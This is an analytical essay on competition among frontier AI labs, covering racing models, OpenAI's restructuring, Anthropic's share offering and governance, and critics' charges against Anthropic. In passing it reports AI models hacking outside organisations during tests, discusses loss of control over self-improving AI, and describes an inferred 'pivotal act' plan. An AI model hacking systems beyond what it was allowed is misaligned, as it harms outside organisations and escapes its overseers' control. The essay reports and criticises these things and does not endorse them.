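The model also treats every precaution as a delay. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that teams have to make a system safe in some respects for it to work at all. The same reader suggested adding a government regulator, which would change the result a great deal. If a law forbade any team to go below *s* = 0.8, a leader with a lead of 0.2 could choose almost complete safety and still win, because the follower could not legally cut safety enough to overtake it. If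 competition is the main problem, labs have good reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, and critics are justified in scrutinizing any lab that opposes such rules.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every firm equally. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms that fear coming second keep racing no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The intuition is that holding back gives a firm little protection, because it still suffers the disaster if its rival causes it.

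*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs in the racing model. It accepts that racing means giving up some safety for speed, but argues that the advantage of winning may be smaller than racers believe, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a lab that raced would be making a mistake even by its own standards. People do make such mistakes, and the model assumes only that racers believe the prize is worth it.

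In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, as saying that such commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The leader's reasoning in the model is nearly the same. The blog's author, a critic, accepts this logic and says it is what worries him, because the promise could be dropped without anyone being dishonest. He also notes that Anthropic's valuation had risen from about $4 billion to $380 billion since it made the promise, but concedes that he can't show one caused the other.

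### OpenAI's path from charity to corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders wanted to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2019 they had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed. They set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

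The cap was related to the windfall clause, a proposal that AI companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits. In the race model, sharing the prize lowers *e* because a firm loses less when a rival wins.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit that controlled it would have received shares and given up control. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now ran a competitor, had already sued, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. Twelve former employees asked to file a brief supporting part of his case. Others, whose supporters included Hinton, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. They said the nonprofit's control was worth more to the public than any payment for it,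 because only that control legally obliged the company to put its mission first.

OpenAI answered that investors wanted ordinary shares and that a better-funded nonprofit could do more good. In court it described Musk as a competitor trying to slow it down. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the change while the case was pending. Two months later, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

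OpenAI completed the restructuring, which removed its profit caps, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the company and appoints its board. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. As a condition of not objecting, the attorneys general required directors to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security, and left a Foundation committee with the power to halt a release.

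The outcome doesn't fully vindicate either side. The public kept more than OpenAI had first offered, but only because outsiders intervened. At each step OpenAI's need for capital pushed it towards what investors wanted, and the company dropped the limit on their returns, the most distinctive part of the 2019 arrangement.

### What employees said, and what they could not say

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike and Sutskever led the team, and both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources,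 that OpenAI had never delivered the 20%.

Heads of research teams nearly always want more resources, so Leike's complaint should be treated with some caution. But OpenAI had named a figure in advance, and it dissolved the team soon after he left. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), so he wasn't objecting to frontier AI as such. His move is also a small example of competition helping safety, since a lab that neglects its safety researchers can lose them to a rival.

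The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, but hadn't tied them to earned shares. It began removing them that June.

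Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Nanda, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", on 4 June 2024. They argued that the labs know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have little duty to tell anyone, and have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts and most of the dangers weren't illegal. The signatories asked companies to avoid agreements that silence criticism about risk, provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail.

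A lab's own staff are best placed to notice it cutting corners, but they already have a financial reason to stay quiet, because they hold shares that lose value if the public learns about it. A non-disparagement clause adds a further penalty for speaking out. OpenAI's employment terms also fit greed better than competition, since no rival forced it to threaten its former employees.

### Anthropic sells shares to the public

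Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a share offering and began trading on 19 November 2026, the largest such debut on record. Mint reported that the sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. It also reported that the day before, the Center for AI Safety had used the MisAnthropic Statement to accuse Anthropic of abandoning its safety commitments.

In the registration statement it filed with the US financial regulator on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that Claude helps to build each new version of itself. It said this was "continuously accelerating our pace of development" and strengthening the company's lead, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In April 2026, the value of Claude's work inside the company, at the prices customers pay, passed what Anthropic spent on its staff, excluding shares. Anthropic also acknowledged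 in the filing that using AI to build AI "could pose a considerable safety risk", but said it believed its safety techniques would let it manage the risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

Six weeks earlier, Amodei had asked the industry to slow down. The two statements are compatible only if labs slow down together. The blogger thezvi reads the filing that way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. By his account, Anthropic won't slow down alone, apart from letting in outside evaluators, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. This is the position of the leader in the race model, who would choose more safety if the follower couldn't take advantage.

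In filings, companies describe their growth as attractively as the law allows, and lawyers write the risk sections to protect them. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, explained in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosing risks limits a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. So the 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing are not much evidence of candour. Thezvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The passage about acceleration is more telling, because Anthropic presents it as a reason to buy the shares.

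Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei the day after the filing. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding'* reported that she quoted the company's own warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and argued that a large inflow of money from public investors would speed up the technology during a debate about its safety. Her ten questions, with answers due by 3 November, covered Anthropic's ties to partners such as Amazon and the chip company Broadcom, and how it could justify a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026).

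She also worried about savers. Index providers this year dropped the waiting periods that kept newly listed companies out of the big indexes, so retirement funds that track an index have to buy Anthropic quickly, whatever the price. On the eve of the listing, Warren said the company "fails to answer for" the threat to people's retirements and to the financial system, Common Dreams reported in *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*.

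Much of Warren's letter concerns the risk to investors rather than the danger of the technology, but the two are linked politically. Savage Minds' *Anthropic's IPO*, which calls for Congress to license frontier AI before any such listing, predicts that once tens of millions of households own the shares, investors will fight any proposal to slow down. The offering sold only about 5% of the company, so that group of investors will grow slowly, but it partly exists already. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that AI shares accounted for nearly three-quarters of this year's gains in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

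Another concern in the essay is Anthropic's long-term contracts for computing power, most of which it can't cancel. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage thezvi quotes, put them at about $450 billion over seven to ten years. If the payments were even, they would come to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, against revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September. Anthropic could still survive a pause of some months. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and has since raised $81 billion more. Together these would cover more than three years of payments with no revenue, leaving aside wages and other costs. Thezvi counts roughly $800 billion of commitments, and even then the money would last about two years. But a pause would put Anthropic behind its competitors, which again suggests that competition, more than financial need, keeps it from stopping.

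Altman said in September that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety, and put off OpenAI's own listing. The delay required little sacrifice, since OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until the following year.

### Whether commerce also pays for safety

Labs reply that frontier safety research needs frontier models, which cost billions, and that revenue pays for them. Leike's work at Anthropic would be impossible at a university. The labs' argument is correct but incomplete, because for now investors pay as well as customers. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, though by its own adjusted measure it made a profit of $1.6 billion.

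But labs raise money for safety and capability together, and they decide how to split it. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in 2025 operating expenses on computing power to train and run its models. That figure doesn't separate safety research from everything else. A lab that wanted to rely on this reply could publish the share it spends on safety and let auditors check it. OpenAI made a promise of that kind with its 20% commitment but, according to Fortune, didn't keep it.

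The second commercial reply is that customers want systems they can rely on. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* makes this part of the company's pitch, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company's filing describes capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing". This argument has some merit. A bank that loses records because of an AI agent's mistake will take its business elsewhere. Anthropic led the market for business customers in late 2025, with a 32% share, and had a reputation as the careful lab. It also warns investors that it might have to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense if a dangerous ability was discovered after release.

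But customers can reward only the kind of safety they notice. They would pay to avoid an agent that deletes their files, but they can't see whether a model that behaves well at work would behave well with far more power. Buyers also don't bear the harm that falls on strangers, such as when a model helps somebody else build a weapon. In the model's terms, the market would set a minimum for *s*, and competition would still push each team down towards it.

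Shareholders overlook the same risk for a different reason. The essay in Savage Minds attributes this to limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state grants this privilege on the assumption that insurance or compensation will cover any damage, but nobody can compensate for a catastrophe afterwards. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that measure, an AI disaster that killed a million people would cost more than $10 trillion, while the owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose at most about 15% of that sum. In the extreme case of extinction, no investor can gain by pricing the risk correctly because, as thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone.

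Amodei lists decisions made for safety that he says cost Anthropic money, and OpenAI held back a new model in September after poor results in safety tests. Companies clearly do sometimes put safety ahead of profit, but it is unclear what would make them do so if the stakes were higher and a rival was close.

### What the corporate structures can compel

Anthropic's main answer is its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose. OpenAI's commercial arm has had the same legal form since 2025. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) judged Anthropic's status more important than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, but the Foundation appoints the commercial arm's whole board, a power that public benefit status does not confer.

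The status protects directors who choose caution, because shareholders will struggle to sue them for turning down a profitable release. It does much less to force caution on directors who don't want it. Judges will generally accept any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved it. Only shareholders, not the people a company harms, can sue under this duty. In a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, so a modest charity could now buy enough to sue, though judges would still apply the same lenient standard.

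The purpose also restricts the company less than it sounds. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation, which commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI for the improvement of humanity. The current version refers to humanity's long-term benefit. Under both versions, the company exists to develop advanced AI, so directors who decided that nobody should build it would have a hard time showing that they were serving that purpose.

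Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more unusual. It is meant to have five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. They can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They can't dismiss Amodei, run the company or block a particular model. To stop a release against his wishes, they would have to replace directors until a majority was willing to overrule him.

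The founders also cast 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters through one special share, however many shares the public buys. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to use that vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee because the trust controls the board, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee.

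So the arrangement limits shareholders far more than it limits the founders. It protects against pressure from impatient investors, but it also removes a check on the founders' own judgment, since shareholders frightened by a reckless decision couldn't vote them out.

The other frontier labs have weaker structural safeguards against commercial pressure. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, and Google's founders have similar control of its parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, according to CNBC.

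Legal power may also fail when somebody uses it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had no duty to investors, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. They were waiting to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were gone. Money wasn't the only reason, since the board had explained itself badly and many employees were loyal to Altman or thought the decision was wrong. But the episode suggests that a board can't enforce an unpopular decision if the staff can leave and an investor will hire them. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem, and Anthropic's employees hold far more valuable shares.

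Even a trust that worked perfectly would answer only part of the charge, because it could stop people at Anthropic from cutting corners for money but couldn't change how close the nearest rival was. In the race model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 can't go above a safety level of 0.4 without losing, no matter who controls it. It could choose to lose, ask for rules that bind everyone, or stop caring who wins. OpenAI took the last approach when it promised in its Charter to assist a safety-conscious rival, and Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, would be an obvious candidate.

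## The defence that someone less careful would build it

OpenAI's old promise to help a careful rival is unusual. Labs more often say they have to stay in the race so that somebody worse doesn't win it. The defence has four premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whatever this lab does.
2. A careful lab at the frontier makes the outcome less dangerous than it would otherwise be.
3. This lab is more careful than its competitors.
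4. It will still be careful when the stakes are highest.

Philosophers call this defence a replaceability argument, because it depends on what somebody else would have done instead. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that someone else would have done his work if he hadn't.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an out-of-work chemist who objects to chemical weapons. A laboratory that researches them offers him a job, and if he turns it down, a keener chemist will take it and push the research further. Williams thought George could still reasonably refuse. Even if George should accept, he only fills a vacancy, much like someone who joins an existing AI lab. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes such a move, from a grant-making foundation to a job helping to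 design Claude's character. Founding a new AI company adds a competitor, so founders need a stronger argument than George does.

### Each careful lab and its successor

In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. OpenAI launched in December 2015, and its founders wrote that the world would need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

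Amodei clashed with Altman over safety and other issues, then founded Anthropic in 2021 with six other former OpenAI employees, according to Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*. Musk launched xAI in July 2023, less than four months after signing the open letter that called for a pause. He said he would pause AI if he could, but that it didn't seem realistic. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence.

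This history counts against the premise that a careful lab stays careful. OpenAI was an early example of the strategy, but Anthropic's founders rejected the company's approach to safety. The history also shows that when several people find the argument convincing, each starts a lab to correct the last one, and the number of competitors grows.

Anthropic gave its version of this defence in *Anthropic core views on AI safety* in March 2023. The company wrote that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for the future it expected. It argued that the worst safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers needed frontier models to study them. It also said it didn't want to speed up capabilities progress. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began releasing it only when the gap between Claude and publicly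 available models had narrowed.

In an online discussion of the essay *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, one reader gave the company credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, since an earlier release would probably have brought it investment and publicity. Another reader thought that, even on Anthropic's own assumptions, working out how to slow the race should have been a top priority. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, objected that the company hadn't discussed the strong incentives its founders, funders and staff would all have to speed up, or how its actions would affect other labs. The second omission is serious because the whole defence can depend on that effect.

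### When a careful lab makes things worse

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful lab stays out. If it enters, it has a 30% chance of finishing first, and the risk is only 10% if it does. The total is then

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%,

so the lab's entry removes 3 points of risk. But suppose its entry also makes everyone hurry, itself included, and that the hurry adds 4 points whoever wins. The total becomes

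0.7 × 24% + 0.3 × 14% = 21%,

and the world would have been safer without the careful lab.

Call the risk without the lab *R*, the risk if the lab wins *r*, its chance of winning *p*, and the points added by hurry *h*. Entry lowers the total only if

*h* < *p* × (*R* − *r*),

which is 3 points in this example. The lab's care helps only in the 30% of cases where it wins, while the hurry does harm in every case. This is why a lab can be twice as safe as its competitors and still raise the total risk.

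The result also depends on things the simple version leaves out.

| What happens | Total risk |
| --- | --- |
| The lab stays out | 20% |
| It enters and nothing else changes | 17% |
| It enters and everyone hurries | 21% |
| Everyone hurries, but rivals copy the lab's precautions, which takes 2 points off their risk | 19.6% |
| Everyone hurries, and the lab cuts corners, which adds 6 points to its own risk | 22.8% |
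| Nobody hurries, but the lab takes its 30% chance entirely from a rival whose risk was 12% | 19.4% |

The last row matters for Anthropic because its founders came from OpenAI. If they had stayed, they might have made OpenAI more careful, so comparing Anthropic with OpenAI as it is today probably makes Anthropic look better than it should. But they might also have lost every argument there, in which case their leaving did not make OpenAI any less careful.

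The gap between *R* and *r* also depends on how hard alignment is. If it's easy, careless labs will mostly succeed too. If current methods can't achieve it, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the careful lab will fail along with the others. The defence is strongest between these cases, where safety takes serious effort but is achievable.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, takes that middle view. He argues that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. He writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Amodei is surely right that care changes the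 odds for today's systems. But the alignment problem is whether care would change them much for a system its developers can't supervise, and nobody has solved it.

### The race to the top

Amodei's main answer to the worry about haste is the "race to the top", his claim that when a careful company at the frontier shows that a responsible practice is workable, competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to adopt it. The term doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

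For example, many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them get hired.

Some evidence suggests that rivals copy safety practices. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. By February 2025, Meta had published one and xAI had published a draft. But Anthropic's example was not the only influence, because governments were also pressing for such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish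 them.

In a clearer and more recent case, Anthropic promised this autumn to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise. thezvi calls the commitment excellent, but says neither lab has given the evaluators everything that "employee-like" implies, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. One lab can therefore copy another's promise before either has fully kept it. A rival that copied Anthropic's framework could also copy its retreat in February 2026, when it stopped promising that it would pause alone.

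Thezvi's deeper objection is that Anthropic, by leading, encourages other companies to match both its precautions and its capabilities. The spread of its precautions might justify the faster progress if they would be good enough for superintelligence. He thinks they are nowhere near good enough, so in his view rivals would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, with inadequate protection.

The lab may not have to lead, either. Amodei says the strategy works far better at the frontier, but thezvi reports that he also accepts it can work from second or joint first place. In the worked example, a lab slightly behind the leader would lose some influence and some of its chance of winning, but would also add less to the pressure to hurry.

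### The appeal to China

Every major American lab makes some version of this argument. Altman wrote in The Washington Post in 2024 that the world had to choose between democratic and authoritarian AI. The next year, Hassabis co-wrote a Google post saying that democracies should lead in AI development. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, Amodei wrote in July 2026 that his main concern was authoritarian governments building stronger AI than the United States has and using it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression at home. His worry goes beyond carelessness, since an AI that obeyed a dictator perfectly would be just as bad.

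The danger he describes is real and is a reason for some American company to be ahead of China, but it doesn't explain why five of them should race each other. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI and Google would still have been ahead of the Chinese labs.

Amodei's own account of China also makes the threat look less urgent. He says Chinese labs can't build more powerful models than American ones without American chips. They can narrow the gap through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, but he says this would leave them a few months behind. If he is right, China's progress depends partly on America's, and Chinese labs would have less to copy if American labs slowed down. But Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, so an American lab might still have little room to slow down.

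The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up on building one, so he left the project. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. People who start a dangerous project because of a rival may find other reasons to continue once the rival is gone.

Amodei also gives other reasons. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mentioning the benefits of AI as well as authoritarian states, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. "Infeasible" fits the claim that someone else would build it. "Undesirable" is a separate claim, which he would need to defend even if nobody else were racing. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he wouldn't,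 his rivals aren't his real reason for building, and he has to rely on the argument about lives saved.

### Calvin's nine criticisms and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who had accused OpenAI of intimidation, challenged Anthropic's claim to be careful. Anthropic had shown a small number of congressional offices a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state AI law, and the draft had just leaked. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the company wanted any override to be narrow and would revise the wording, but that some members of Congress wouldn't pass a bill without an override.

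Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year, and Amodei answered him at length on X. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints the reply and summarises where the two disagree.

| What Calvin criticised | Amodei's answer |
| --- | --- |
| A custom chip team, $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending of computing power to speed up AI research, and Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business that predates his call for a slower pace |
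| Dropping the commitments to slow or stop alone, and adding a weaker framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company | The company needs flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later walked back, blaming Claude's hacking incidents on a misconfiguration; the comment that "you can't do safety from second place"; and the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

The first answer is weak because Anthropic could cut back its spending on faster AI research whenever it liked, even though the spending began before September. The second is more reasonable, because rules written for weaker models may fit stronger ones badly. But a company that can change its rules whenever they become inconvenient is asking outsiders to trust its judgment, which Calvin was questioning.

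Amodei also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money. Its filters against biological weapons block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point for their own products. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, and it supports limits on chip exports, which annoys partners it depends on. It lobbied for SB 53 and says it wanted a stronger version. In February 2026 it refused to lift some restrictions on military use of Claude, and it is still in a legal fight with the White House over them.

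The best item on his list is the delayed release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, because a company interested only in revenue would not have held the model back. Anthropic had it in February but didn't release it generally until June. In the meantime it gave access to selected partners so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing this.

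The same example is awkward for him in another way, because a lab with a lead of several months is setting the pace, whatever it intended in 2023. The lab can also use a model it keeps from customers to build the next one.

A company's willingness to make sacrifices is good evidence that it means what it says. It is weaker evidence that the company is making catastrophe less likely, because a sacrifice can be large without removing much risk. Supporting export controls loses Anthropic goodwill, but the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. thezvi doesn't regard any of Amodei's examples as a cynical scheme, though he thinks other considerations forced the company's decision in several cases.

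Amodei called harsh criticism of large companies healthy and admitted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. His 30 November essay says a federal bill should mainly set minimum standards and let states go further in most areas, which is much closer to what the draft's critics wanted. A company that corrects itself under criticism is easier to trust, though here the correction came after a leak.

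### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In the thread announcing his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thinks the staff's worry is sincere, and he says that executives and senior researchers tone down in public the fears they express in private.

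He worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't taken in what is at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic have, but their reasoning is a form of the replaceability defence, because they believe nobody else will act responsibly and so think they must build human-level AI first despite the risk.

He mainly objects to treating the race as fixed. He argues that a company should be extraordinarily confident that no better course is available before it tries to solve alignment in a hurry. He thinks there may be a better course, because events like the attack on Hugging Face have made it more realistic for American labs to agree to slow down. Preventing a worldwide race would be harder and might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models.

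Coxon is well placed to report what his colleagues believe, but he has no special knowledge of whether governments or rival labs would keep an agreement, and the defence depends heavily on whether they would. Still, a lab that says the race can't be stopped ought to show that it has tried to stop it.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a three-sentence statement titled *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories complain that Anthropic is trying to be the first to build self-improving AI, although the company has warned that people could lose control of such AI and that it could put great power in few hands. They accuse Anthropic of using its safety image to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude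 that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call its conduct a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

The site lists about ninety people, many of whom rarely agree about AI. Nate Soares of MIRI signed, as did Émile Torres, who has spent years attacking the movement Soares belongs to. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, appears near Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Steven Pinker, Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and a former prime minister of Nepal are also on the list. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, as saying that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything."

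The signatories are so varied that one faction's theory is unlikely to explain the complaint. They also disagree about the remedy. Tegmark wants Anthropic to stop, while Verdon presumably wants everyone to go faster without warnings about doom. Some of them have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, depends on open-weight models, which Anthropic has warned about, and Hendrycks has advised xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

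In the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the organisers supported the statement with three charges, some of which hold up better than others.

The charge that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while promoting it to investors is well supported. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the company's share filing presents Claude's work on its successors as a "virtuous cycle". Anthropic disclosed the danger in the same filing, but that doesn't remove the conflict between warning about the technology and profiting from it.

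*Anthropic weakened its safety policy.* The facts here aren't in dispute, since the company did drop its promise to pause alone.

The evidence that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills is mixed. Anthropic did bargain for weaker enforcement in California's SB 1047, but OpenAI and Meta opposed that bill outright. The leaked draft bill is stronger evidence for the charge than Anthropic's record on SB 1047.

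Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National when the statement appeared. Amodei's essay twelve days later defends the strategy in general terms.

The replaceability defence can hold even if all three charges are true, because it requires only that Anthropic be safer than whichever company would otherwise take its place, not that it be safe. But Anthropic doesn't stand out from its rivals in preventing its models from hacking outside organisations. According to KTVU, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed such incidents between July and September. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, while Google disclosed its own after The Wall Street Journal asked. That suggests Anthropic reports incidents more carefully, though not necessarily that it contains its models better.

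The charge about safety branding is a stronger objection to the defence, because it concerns how Anthropic's entry affects everyone else. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira argued that a company so worried about AI makes it acceptable for anyone to build AI. His opponent, Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well positioned to work on safety but agreed that it would be better if nobody were advancing towards superintelligence. If Shapira is right, the most trusted lab may do the most to bring in talented people who would otherwise have stayed away.

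### Soares, and a longer analysis of the strategy

The day after the statement, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you expect to do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that supposedly make it necessary.

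Soares thinks Anthropic is failing in that duty. He cites a September interview in which the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and said that Coxon hadn't been mainly concerned about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately, and his resignation thread does criticise both companies by name.

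Soares exposes a gap in the worked example, which compares a lab that enters the race only with one that stays out and does nothing. A group that can raise billions and get governments' attention has other options, such as using that influence to stop the race. Amodei can reply that governments listen because Anthropic is at the frontier, and that he has called for a slower pace and for government power to block releases. Almost nobody could meet Soares's standard of "everything in your power". But evading a direct question about extinction is hard to defend by any standard, especially for someone who says public warnings are part of his strategy.

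*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a much longer critique posted on LessWrong on 29 November, infers from Anthropic's behaviour a plan the company has not announced. In its account, Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then spend its lead on alignment research while rivals catch up. After that, it would let AI improve itself the rest of the way and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step drastic enough to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI.

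CA23 credits Anthropic with laying out a full plan for getting through the danger, which few other groups have done. It also credits the company with models that misbehave less in ordinary ways than OpenAI's, commercial success that helps it influence policy, and probably some improvement in its competitors' safety practices. It also raises the possibility that people today aren't very moral, which might give Anthropic a reason to gather power. That is a strange point in a company's favour, and it would alarm anyone who thinks the labs lack the authority to decide for everyone.

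CA23 also accepts that the strategy might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. But then careless rivals would also avoid most accidents, and *R* − *r* would be close to zero. Anthropic would have to argue that it deserves the resulting power more than its rivals do.

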